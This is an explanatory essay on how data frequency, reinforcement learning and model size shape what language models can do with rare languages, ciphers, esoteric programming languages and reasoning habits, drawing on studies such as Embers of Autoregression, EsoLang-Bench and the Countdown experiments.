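When the formula included only a language's own text, it explained 70% of the variation in multilingual results on held-out data. Adding all other text raised this to 98%. Giving the main helper languages their own weights also improved predictions for language mixtures not used to fit the formula (R² rose from 0.66 to 0.82).

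To compare particular pairs of languages, Longpre and colleagues trained a model on 42 billion tokens of one language. They then trained another model on equal parts of that language and a second language, and counted the tokens it needed to predict the first language equally well. If it needs 84 billion in total, it has trained on the same 42 billion tokens of the first language, so the second language made no difference and the pair scores zero. A total of 63 billion would score +0.5, and 105 billion would score −0.5. They measured 80 pairs this way and estimated the rest from other training data.

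English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, more than any other language. Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese helped one another, as did Swedish and Norwegian. But a typical second language was a slight hindrance in these 2-billion-parameter models, with pairs averaging −0.23 when they shared a script and −0.39 when they did not. How much one language helped another did not predict how much it was helped in return (r = −0.11).

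Part of the hindrance comes from the network's limited capacity. The researchers estimate that covering four times as many languages without doing worse on any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, because training on one language partly helps with the others. All of these results concern how well a model predicts text, which is not quite the same as how well it solves problems. However, the Swahili experiment suggests that a model that reads a language well can apply much of what it learned elsewhere.

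### Translating Kalamang from a grammar book

Transfer needs some connection between the rare language and the common ones, and the training text may barely provide one for the smallest languages. Kalamang, spoken in Indonesia, has almost no presence on the web. Tanzer and colleagues found that models that had not learned Kalamang could translate between it and English when the prompt included a grammar book. The models seemed to learn the language as a linguist might, by reading how its words and sentences work.

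A grammar book contains explanations, such as where the verb goes, and sample sentences with English translations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (Aycock et al., 2024) tested which of these helps language models translate. Almost all of the improvement came from the translated sentences. The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, two languages with a small presence in the training text. The team also trained a conventional translation model that performed as well as a language model with a grammar book. They found no evidence that the language models used the explanations effectively when translating, although they recommend grammatical data for other linguistic tasks.

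The experiment dates from 2024, and later models may get more from an explanation. A spy's briefing can list the facts of a cover story, but if the Kalamang finding carries over, transcripts of real conversations would improve the spy's conversation more than advice on how to hold one.

### Common and rare versions of one task

Languages differ in grammar, script and vocabulary as well as in frequency. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tries to isolate the effect of frequency by comparing pairs of tasks that are about equally complex but not equally common. One pair uses shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A shift of 3 is better known than a shift of 2 because Julius Caesar used it. GPT-4 had to answer without working through the steps first.

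| Common task | Rare task | GPT-4 on the common task | GPT-4 on the rare task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 3 | Decode a shift of 2 | 76% | 2% |
| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort them in reverse | 80% | 32% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Encode a sentence in Pig Latin | Encode it in an invented variant | 39% | 13% |

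(The formula with 9/5 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the web is full of examples of it.)

GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages encoded with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and fewer than 3% with any of the other 22. Those three shifts are also the most common in C4, the web corpus. People use a shift of 1 to explain ciphers, and forum users hide spoilers with a shift of 13. Someone who could decode shifts of 1 and 3 would surely manage 2, so GPT-4 had apparently learned particular ciphers without learning the general method, or at least couldn't apply it without writing out the steps.

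"Alphabetical order" appears about 150 times as often in C4 as "reverse alphabetical order", but for numbers, ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers with 82% accuracy in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so reversing an order is not hard in itself. GPT-4 also spelled 99.9% of a thousand single-token words correctly, which suggests that spelling puzzles are not unfair to models merely because they see tokens instead of letters.

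Pig Latin shows the effect on a finer scale. English speakers form it by moving a word's opening consonants to the end and adding "-ay", but they disagree about words that begin with a vowel. In one large corpus, McCoy and colleagues found 68 mentions of the version that adds "-way" to these words, and fewer of the versions that add "-ay", "-yay" or "-hay". GPT-4 was less accurate at encoding sentences in the rarer versions, with accuracy falling from 42% to 23%, although the versions differ by only a letter or so in some words. Frequency made no significant difference when GPT-4 turned Pig Latin back into English. Stripping off an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one, so models may have more trouble writing in a rare language than the exam scores suggest.

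### Probable and improbable answers

A common task can also have a rare answer. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 messages encoded with the familiar cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. It decoded 51% of the messages that were ordinary sentences, but only 13% of those that were jumbles of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was an ordinary sentence and 53% if it was an improbable one. The probability of the input mattered much less.

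They explain this with Bayes' rule. In the logarithmic form used earlier for personas, the comparison between the right sentence and a rival is

log₂(odds of right over rival) = bits of evidence from the coded letters + log₂(P(right) / P(rival))

Only one sentence fits the coded letters exactly, so for a perfect decoder the evidence would be overwhelming and the second term would not matter. The evidence is weaker for a network that decodes imperfectly. Suppose its decoding favours the right sentence by 15 bits, but a rival sentence is a million times more common in English, which favours the rival by 20 bits. The rival then comes out ahead by 5 bits. This would account for GPT-4's errors. Given a shift of 12 and the hidden message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but the wrong sentence.

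Models can favour particular answers even when they have no evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. An unbiased model would have spread its probability evenly over the 26 possible shifts, including zero. All three clearly favoured some shifts, but their preferences differed.

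### What changes when the model can work through the steps

OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to write out its working at length before answering. McCoy and the same four colleagues tested it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 did about equally well on both versions.

The gap came back when the tasks were harder. Given lists in which every word began with the letter "i", o1 sorted much better in alphabetical than in reverse order. It also decoded a shift of 13 better than a shift of 12 when the hidden message was improbable. Rare tasks could require more tokens even when accuracy was nearly equal. o1 scored 100% on first-letter acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones, but used far more tokens on the latter. The probability of the answer still had a large effect, and accuracy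 on ciphers fell from 92% for the most probable messages to 47% for the least probable.

Later reasoning models have nearly closed the gap between common and rare ciphers. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) tested models on 25 examples of each of the 25 shifts and let them write out their steps. OpenAI's o3-mini got 98.4% right at its highest reasoning setting. GPT-4o, which lacks reasoning training, got 79.5%, and Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, got 44.2%. The two weaker models improved when they first wrote their own instructions. Each devised a strategy for each of three sample questions, without seeing the answers, and then merged the strategies into a single set of instructions. GPT-4o then scored 84.8% and Llama 61.4%, and the gains tended to be larger on the less common shifts. So Llama initially scored low partly because it did not use a procedure it was able to work out.

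### Programming in languages nobody uses

Esoteric programming languages, which people invent as jokes or puzzles, are a harder test of the same kind. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a program in Shakespeare reads like a play. All of them can express any program that Python can. In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five models the same 80 problems in ordinary and esoteric languages. The best models solved every problem in Python, but in the esoteric languages no model solved more than 11.2%, even with the documentation in the prompt. Adding three worked examples raised the average by only 0.8 points.

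In the rarest languages, GPT-5.4 mostly failed to write valid code. It made more errors of logic in Brainfuck and in Befunge-98, whose programs run in different directions across a grid. For example, it recognised the right algorithm but then moved the wrong way across the grid. Rarity alone does not explain these failures. The code-hosting site GitHub lists about 685,000 projects tagged Python and only 2,028 tagged Brainfuck, but among the rare languages the models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 tagged projects, and GPT-5.4 solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125. The inventors of these languages also made them awkward on purpose, and human programmers struggle with them too, so the 89-point drop from Python overstates the effect of rarity.

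Worked examples help more when the rare language resembles a common one. Wang, Amjith and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, tested models on Pyth, a compressed relative of Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, examples in the prompt raised accuracy on Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%.

The low scores on EsoLang-Bench did not last long. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, June 2026) reports results on the same problems, in four of the five languages, for models working as agents that could edit files, run code and submit solutions to hidden tests. *The Metaprogramming Reflex* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the average share solved as 99.7% for GPT-5.4, 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 11.3% for Kimi K2.5.

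GPT-5.4 scored at most 11.2% in the first study, where it could see the results of running its code and try again up to five times. The improvement in the second study came mainly from a change of method. As Vaughan explains, the strong agents wrote Python programs that generated most of the unfamiliar code. An agent can, for example, write a Python function that turns any text into the Brainfuck commands that print it, test the function once and then reuse it. Tools alone were not enough, since Sharma, Thorat and Chopra found that more test runs and longer outputs improved the stronger agents but barely helped the weaker ones.

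### Rare roles made of common skills

Qwen3-4B handled Swahili problems by turning them into English, and the coding agents handled Brainfuck by way of Python. In both cases a model applied a common skill to a rare form by converting the task into a familiar one. None of these experiments had a model play a character, so any lesson for agents is an inference, but it seems that a model in a rare role could use the same method.

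Very little text describes a retired judge who runs a smuggling ring, but there is plenty about the law of evidence, shipping schedules and how to calm a nervous colleague. A strong model should be able to play the judge about as competently as it does those things separately. Playing a safecracker who opens antique locks by touch is different because few people have that skill, and fewer have written down how it feels when a lock begins to give. The model won't get this skill by combining what it knows about law and shipping, and the Kalamang result suggests that a written explanation in the prompt might not help much either.

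Playing the judge could still be harder than the tests suggest. McCoy and colleagues told the model exactly which rule to apply, while the judge would have to notice which skill a situation requires. The conversion also takes time, as o1's extra tokens show, and a suspicious customs officer may expect an immediate answer. Finally, the coding agents could run a program and see at once whether it worked, while a smuggler might not learn of a mistake until the police arrive.

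The probability of the answer may matter more than the rarity of the role, especially for exceptionally capable agents, whose best move will sometimes be one that hardly anyone would think of or write down. GPT-4 replaced strange but correct messages with ordinary sentences, and a model playing a brilliant strategist might similarly replace a strange but correct plan with a conventional one. Reasoning helps, but o1 was still about half as accurate on the least probable messages as on the most probable. o3-mini did very well on the later cipher tests, but those tests did not separate probable answers from improbable ones, so they don't show how much of this tendency remains.

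## Rare reasoning habits and what reinforcement learning makes of them

Reasoning models decode rare ciphers well because they write out their working before they answer. Good working includes checking results and dropping unproductive approaches, but people rarely publish that part. Textbooks print the proof that worked without the failed attempts, and published code mostly leaves out the versions that crashed. Training text therefore contains many correct next steps but few cases of somebody noticing that the last step was wrong.

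Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked for four habits in 200,000 randomly sampled documents of mathematical web text. The habits were verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning a failing approach), subgoal setting (breaking a problem into steps) and backward chaining (working backwards from the goal). The researchers used a language model to count these habits in each document. Verification and backtracking were infrequent, even in text selected for its mathematical reasoning.

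### Two models learn a number puzzle

In Countdown, a puzzle from a television game show, the player combines a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Gandhi and colleagues chose the puzzle because it requires very little mathematical knowledge but a lot of searching.

Two base models of about 3 billion parameters, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, went through identical reinforcement learning. For 250 steps, each model made four attempts at every puzzle it was given, and a program rewarded correct answers. Both models started about equally bad. Around step 30, Qwen began writing much longer answers and getting more of them right. Qwen finished at about 60% accuracy and Llama at about 30%.

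Qwen's improvement coincided with a rise in verification and backtracking, while Llama showed little of either throughout. Even before training, Qwen used all four habits considerably more often than Llama on the same puzzles. Llama-3.1-70B, a much larger model, used them more than the smaller Llama but still seldom backtracked.

Late in training, Qwen's written reasoning changed again. Earlier it had included remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but now Qwen just tried one expression after another until one worked. Its reasoning looked less like a person thinking aloud, while its competence was still rising.

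### Teaching the habits first

To test whether the habits caused the improvement, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions to Countdown puzzles using prescribed combinations of habits. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of these solutions, then started the same reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen.

To test whether writing more would have been enough to improve Llama, the researchers trained it on examples with empty reasoning and on others with meaningless filler as long as the real solutions. Llama stayed at 30–35% in both cases. Training on empty reasoning also harmed Qwen, which stopped using the reasoning habits it already had.

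Surprisingly, Llama learned as well from examples with the right habits and wrong answers as from correct solutions. This makes sense if the model picks up the habits from the examples and gets information about correctness from the reward. A solver that notices a failure and tries again gets several chances to reach the target within one attempt, so it succeeds more often, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever led to the successes.

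When Llama had learned all four habits from examples, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking but weakened backward chaining and subgoal setting. Those two survived, however, when the examples had paired them with backtracking alone. Gandhi and colleagues expect other tasks, such as coding or creative writing, to favour different habits.

All these examples came from Countdown, so the researchers also tried changing the pretraining text. They sorted web mathematics into documents with the habits and documents with almost none, and had Qwen-2.5-32B rewrite both sets as questions, thoughts and answers. Each set came to 8.3 million tokens. They continued Llama's pretraining on one of the two sets, then trained it on Countdown with reinforcement learning. Llama matched Qwen when it had been pretrained on the set with the habits, but improved only a little when it had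 been pretrained on the other.

The enriched set had 8.3 million tokens, about as many as eighty novels and less than a millionth of a ten-trillion-token corpus. Llama was trained on it last, so little later text could weaken its effect, and the same documents scattered through pretraining might have had much less effect. It is also uncertain whether Llama learned the habits from the web authors. The researchers told the rewriting model, Qwen-2.5-32B, to include the habits only in the enriched set, so some of the backtracking may have come from that model.

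*SkillFactory* describes a way to teach such habits without a stronger model. The method rearranges samples of a model's own output into examples of verifying and retrying, and fine-tunes the model on them before reinforcement learning.

### How long it takes to see a rare success

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model actually does during training. Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on each independent attempt. On average, it needs 1/p attempts to produce one success. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

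1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use this expression in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* to show how much weight their training method gives each problem. If every attempt at a problem fails, that problem produces no update.

The same thing happens in GRPO, a common method that compares attempts at the same problem with one another. It gives each attempt an advantage,

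A = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

and makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. With one success in eight attempts, the success gets about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. With eight failures, every score equals the average, so the training has nothing to prefer.

The table below compares success rates (p) of one in a hundred and one in a million. The last row uses the size of a real training run from 2025, which made 1,024 attempts at each of 450 steps. It assumes that every problem attempted had the given p and that p never changed during training.

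| | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed for one success | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| Attempts for a 95% chance of a success | 299 | about 3 million |
| Chance of a success in a group of eight | 7.7% | 0.0008% |
| Expected successes in 460,800 attempts | 4,608 | 0.46 |

If one attempt in a hundred succeeded, the first training step would contain about ten successes. Each success makes similar attempts more likely, so later steps would contain more of them. If only one in a million succeeded, the entire run would more likely than not end without a success, and the model would learn nothing from it.

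Rare habits can easily push p this low. If a solution requires three of them in the right places, and the model produces each independently with a chance of one in a hundred, the chance of the whole solution is one in a million. Raising the chance of each habit to one in ten makes the solution a thousand times more likely, which brings it to one in a thousand. This may be why a small set of examples helped Llama so much.

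A prompt needs only about ten more bits of evidence to select a persona that is a thousand times rarer. But if a model has to find a solution by chance, one that is a thousand times rarer takes a thousand times as many attempts. When a prompt or a few examples can make a behaviour common, doing that first is far more efficient than waiting for the behaviour to appear.

### Whether training adds abilities or draws them out

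If reinforcement learning works only from the model's own successes, it might never add a new ability. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that this was true of the methods then in use. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving both many attempts at the same problems. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a researcher draws n answers to a problem and c are correct, the estimate is

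pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 100 answers of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 2% and pass@10 is about 19%.

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on competition mathematics and measured it as training went on.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
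|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the model did much better on its first attempt but solved slightly fewer problems than before when it had 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with other training methods, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, and in coding and visual reasoning. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once in up to 1,024 attempts, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

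Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score, since faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right number. Yue and colleagues read the model's reasoning on the hardest problems it solved in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For 24 of the 25, at least one solution used valid reasoning. Guessing explains even less of the coding result, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes the base model's existing solutions more likely and somewhat reduces their variety. Sampling the trained model's answers more randomly recovered only part of the lost coverage. A model trained by distillation, on solutions written by a stronger model, did better than its base model at every number of attempts. The stronger model had supplied solutions that the base model would rarely or never have found.

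Yue and colleagues suggest that the size of the search space explains the difference from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch and surpassed human players. A language model can write vastly more texts than a Go player can make moves, and nearly all of those texts are nonsense. Pretraining steers the model towards sensible text, so it sometimes earns a reward, but this also keeps it away from unfamiliar approaches.

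### What pass@k can show

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) disagree in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught a model, one at a time, a set of functions that transform text strings, then used reinforcement learning on problems that required two functions in succession. The model learned to combine pairs it had never seen combined, and to handle longer chains than any in its training. This ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's separate skills. Ordinary next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

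In a blog post on the same experiments, Yuan and colleagues object that earlier studies looked for new abilities on the wrong tasks, ones where the base model already had a decent pass@k. The arithmetic supports this objection. If training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 1% to 90%, pass@256 rises only from 92% to 100%. If training raises the rate from one in a million to 90%, pass@256 rises from 0.03% to 100%. The base model tested by Yue and colleagues already had a pass@256 of 96.2% on MATH500, a standard set of problems, so training could add less than four points. But pass@256 also fell on the competition problems in the table above, where it had about thirty points of room to rise.

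Other work finds that reinforcement learning can bring gains on problems the base model almost never solves. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a small model that learned rules for rewriting strings of symbols. Reinforcement learning let it solve new problems that the base model rarely solved, even with far more attempts. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, also point to ProRL, a project by Liu and colleagues that improved performance on synthetic reasoning tasks where base models were weak.

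Researchers disagree partly over what counts as an ability the base model already has. A base model gives at least a tiny probability to almost every possible text, so with enough attempts it would write almost any solution. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and base their argument on the number of attempts a laboratory can realistically make. AI systems' recent proofs of long-open theorems don't settle the disagreement, because a new proof can combine familiar steps in an unusual way.

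The distinction may matter less for an agent than for a theory of learning. A negotiator who finds the right words once in 256 conversations is a bad negotiator, but would be an excellent one if they found those same words nearly every time. Pass@1 describes competence better when the agent gets only one chance, while Pass@256 is more relevant when the agent can easily try things and check the results, as a programmer can.

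### How much exposure is enough

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what went into most models' pretraining text, which makes it hard to say what reinforcement learning added. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training small, 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. A program built each problem from a chosen number of operations and set it in a scene, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which ruled out lucky guesses.

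In one experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then raised pass@1 on these problems but not pass@128, the same pattern Yue and colleagues had found. Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42%. These gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard.

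Zhang and colleagues call this productive range the "edge of competence". They recommend training on problems that the model usually fails on the first attempt but solves within k attempts, and updating the selection as the model improves. Practice on easier problems can then raise the model's chance of solving a harder one from one in a million to one in a hundred. A calculation with a fixed p leaves out this improvement.

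Their other main experiment varied how much of the pretraining data used a rare scene. Problems in that scene had only two operations, while problems in the common scene covered every length from 2 to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning then used both scenes equally, at every length. When the rare scene made up none of the pretraining data, or only 0.1%, the model failed to transfer its skill to that scene. At 1% it succeeded, even on problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%.

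The model had never seen a long problem in the rare scene during pretraining. It needed only enough simple examples to learn how the scene worked, and could then learn to solve long problems through reinforcement learning. Its solutions to the shorter problems tended to copy structures from the common scene, while more of its solutions to the longer ones had new structures. A rare kind of agent might similarly need only a modest number of simple appearances in the corpus, if the model has learned the complicated skills elsewhere.

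The 1% figure should not be applied to web text, however. If it refers to tokens, it amounts to 100 million in this experiment but 100 billion in a corpus of ten trillion, which is more text than could be found for nearly any single type of character. Recent models handle Swahili well on a much smaller share. Llama needed only 8.3 million tokens of enriched mathematics, fewer than the 10 million that failed here, but it had already been trained on a huge range of text, whereas the small model had been trained only on arithmetic problems. The experiment is better evidence that a minimum exists than of where it lies for a large model.

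Zhang and colleagues also tested mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model trains on text closer to the tasks it will practise. For the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems. Light reinforcement learning gave the best first-attempt results on moderately hard problems, and heavier reinforcement learning did better on the hardest. Zhang and colleagues cite other work in which Llama models, after mid-training on structured reasoning, responded to reinforcement learning about as well as Qwen models did. This finding agrees with the Countdown results and suggests that a developer can make up for a shortage in the original corpus fairly late in training.

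### Knowing the parts but not the whole

A model can have every skill a task requires and still fail to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) proposes two measurements to make before reinforcement learning begins. "Full-solution support" is how often the model produces a complete solution within a feasible number of attempts, measured by pass@k. "Atomic primitive coverage" is how reliably it performs each separate step when told exactly what to do. Qu uses the lowest success rate among the steps as the coverage score, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

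If the model can perform the steps and often completes a solution, reinforcement learning should make its solutions more reliable. If it can perform the steps but almost never completes a solution, it needs help combining them. If it can't perform the steps either, it probably needs to be taught them first.

Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Three small models learned one or both operations, and some versions also saw 100 or 300 examples of the two combined. Each version then went through the same reinforcement learning on problems that mixed F and G in chains of two to four steps. The table shows pass@1 on 150 new problems, before and after reinforcement learning.

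| Earlier training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F only, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

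The models that had learned F and G separately performed each almost perfectly, but solved no test problems in 9,600 attempts. Both Qwen models still scored zero after reinforcement learning. With a hundred examples combining F and G, the models succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to build on those successes.

Gemma's pass@64 on the test problems was zero before training, so it seemed to improve from nothing. When Qu checked the training problems, however, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts each. If it solved each of those six only once, it succeeded about once in 21,000 attempts, which was enough for training to improve it. So a measured pass@64 of zero does not guarantee that training will fail. A forecast has to use the problems the model will train on and a realistic number of attempts.

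Measuring skills separately was less informative. Some models never learned G by itself but were trained on 300 combined examples that included it. They later used G correctly in complete solutions but almost always failed when asked to perform it alone. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that testing skills separately gives a better forecast than pass@k.

These results are hard to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned to combine skills through reinforcement learning. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar conflict. On chained algebra problems, reinforcement learning took its model from solving chains of two parts to solving chains of three to five, but only if earlier training had included some two-part examples. Without them, the model did not improve, although it could solve each part alone. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found that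 reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. Supervised practice at combining functions raised accuracy to between 40% and 48%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61%, with half the token budget.

The most likely explanation is that chance successes were more common in some experiments than in others. Yuan and colleagues found that models learned to combine functions by practicing even simple combinations, but not by practicing each function separately. A chain of two functions has fewer steps to get wrong than a chain of four, so an untrained model is more likely to complete it by luck. Gemma's chance successes on six problems also fit this explanation.

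Results in ordinary mathematics support the same conclusion. In *OMEGA* (2025), models that practised two skills separately often scored above 69% on each, but nearly always failed when a problem needed both. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models practised on pairs of problems in which the answer to one fed into the next. A 4-billion-parameter model then scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% after ordinary practice, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.4%, compared with 58.5%.

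Some combinations remain harder than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, returned to Countdown and grouped solutions by the order in which they combined the numbers. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers and found forms of solution absent from training. They learned to split a puzzle into two balanced halves before they learned long chains in which every step depends on another. Long plans with many dependent steps may therefore be among the last things an agent learns to carry out reliably.

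### Practice for agents

None of these experiments had a model play a character, but the four habits are useful to many kinds of agent. A detective checks an alibi, a general abandons a failing attack, and an architect works backwards from the finished building. Memoirs and case reports, like textbooks, tend to leave out false starts, so the corpus may contain few examples of even famous experts using these habits. A model could still learn them from mathematics and code and use them in the role. It is less certain that it would do so in an unfamiliar role, because Gandhi and colleagues tested the habits only on Countdown.

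Agents that use software have to combine skills all the time. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that can look up the weather, search a database and update a calendar. Each call is fairly easy to make, but arranging them so that the result of one determines the next is harder, so the paper recommends practice on whole tasks. If a plan has ten steps and the model gets each right one time in four, it completes the plan about once in a million attempts. Rewarding partial progress, or starting the model halfway through, makes successes much easier to find.

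Reinforcement learning also requires a way to score each attempt. A program can easily score a million chess games or coding tasks, but nobody can stage a million hostage negotiations. A developer could have another model play the hostage-taker, but the negotiator would then learn whatever works on that model, which might not work on a real hostage-taker. What a model learned from text therefore probably matters more for roles like this than for the role of a programmer.

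Reinforcement learning can also make rare behaviour rarer. The model that solved 23 competition problems before training solved only 19 afterwards, even with up to 1,024 attempts. An agent trained heavily on ordinary business deals could become much better at them but lose an unusual tactic that its base model would occasionally have tried. In a role that depends on unusual tactics, that loss would outweigh the improvement.

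Success at a task also does not show whether an agent resembles any character. In the forum discussion of the persona selection model, one reader expects heavy reinforcement learning to gradually distort the Assistant persona rather than replace it. The resulting agent might descend from a character in the pretraining text but no longer resemble any character there, just as Qwen's later working on Countdown problems no longer resembled a person's. Counting similar characters in the corpus would then tell us little about how skilled such an agent could become.

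## How model size changes what rare data can teach

Developers can also train a bigger network on the same text. The larger BLOOM models correctly answered more questions about rare facts than the smaller ones, so how often a fact must occur before a model learns it depends partly on the model's size. Several groups have tried to work out how fast the required frequency falls as models grow, and why.

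### Skills in order of frequency

As a network grows, its average penalty for wrong predictions falls smoothly, by about the same percentage with each tenfold increase in size. Particular abilities, however, often appear abruptly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a model that accounts for both. They suppose that a network's knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A unit might be a fact or the ability to continue a numbered list, and a network either has it or lacks it. Networks learn the most often useful units first, because those lower the average penalty most. The frequencies follow a power law, so the unit in k-th place helps with a share of predictions proportional to a power of its rank:

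pₖ ∝ k^−(1+a)

where a is a positive number. Michaud and colleagues then assume that every unit takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters has room for about n = N/C units, and the rarest one it learns has the frequency

pₙ ∝ n^−(1+a) ∝ N^−(1+a)

If N grows tenfold, the network has room for ten times as many units, and the last of them is rarer than the smaller network's last unit by a factor of 10^(1+a), which is more than ten.

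The scaling curve gives the value of a. The frequencies of all the unlearned units sum to an amount proportional to n^−a, so the part of the penalty that learning can remove should shrink as N^−a. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for Pythia, a family of open models trained on about 300 billion tokens. With that exponent, a tenfold larger model would reach units about 12 times rarer, but the removable part of its average penalty would fall by only 17%. Rare skills contribute very little to an average over all text, so a small drop in the average penalty can accompany a large gain in rare knowledge.

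### How well the quantization model has held up

Michaud and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. Each input identified one of 500 puzzles and contained a string of 100 zeros and ones. The network had to determine whether three particular positions in the string held an odd or even number of ones. These positions differed from puzzle to puzzle, and the puzzles' frequencies followed a power law. Networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. On any one puzzle, networks below a certain size failed and larger ones succeeded, but average performance across all 500 improved smoothly with size. The mechanism can therefore produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure, but the researchers had built that structure into these data.

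The evidence from real language is weaker. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped those that would adjust the network's parameters in similar ways. They hoped each group would correspond to one unit. When they ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell with an exponent of −1.24, while the scaling curve implied −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the two agree only loosely. On the artificial puzzles, where the true exponent was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1.

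Pythia models also improved gradually with size on most tokens. Most predictions may draw on many units at once, or learning may not come in units at all. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that learning comes in discrete units.

The model also makes the doubtful assumption that the units are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) points out that the model leaves out how skills build on one another, and that the groups it finds often don't correspond to any skill a person would recognise. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the model predicts well how the penalty falls with size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with training steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists rival accounts, including one in which broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill. If that account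 is right, the frequency of a rare skill is a poor guide to when a language model will learn it, because much of the learning may happen on common text.

### Why small models lose rare lessons

Limited capacity alone doesn't explain how training fills a small network with common skills. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this with mixtures of simple tasks. Even their small networks could represent each of the tasks, but they still failed on the rare ones.

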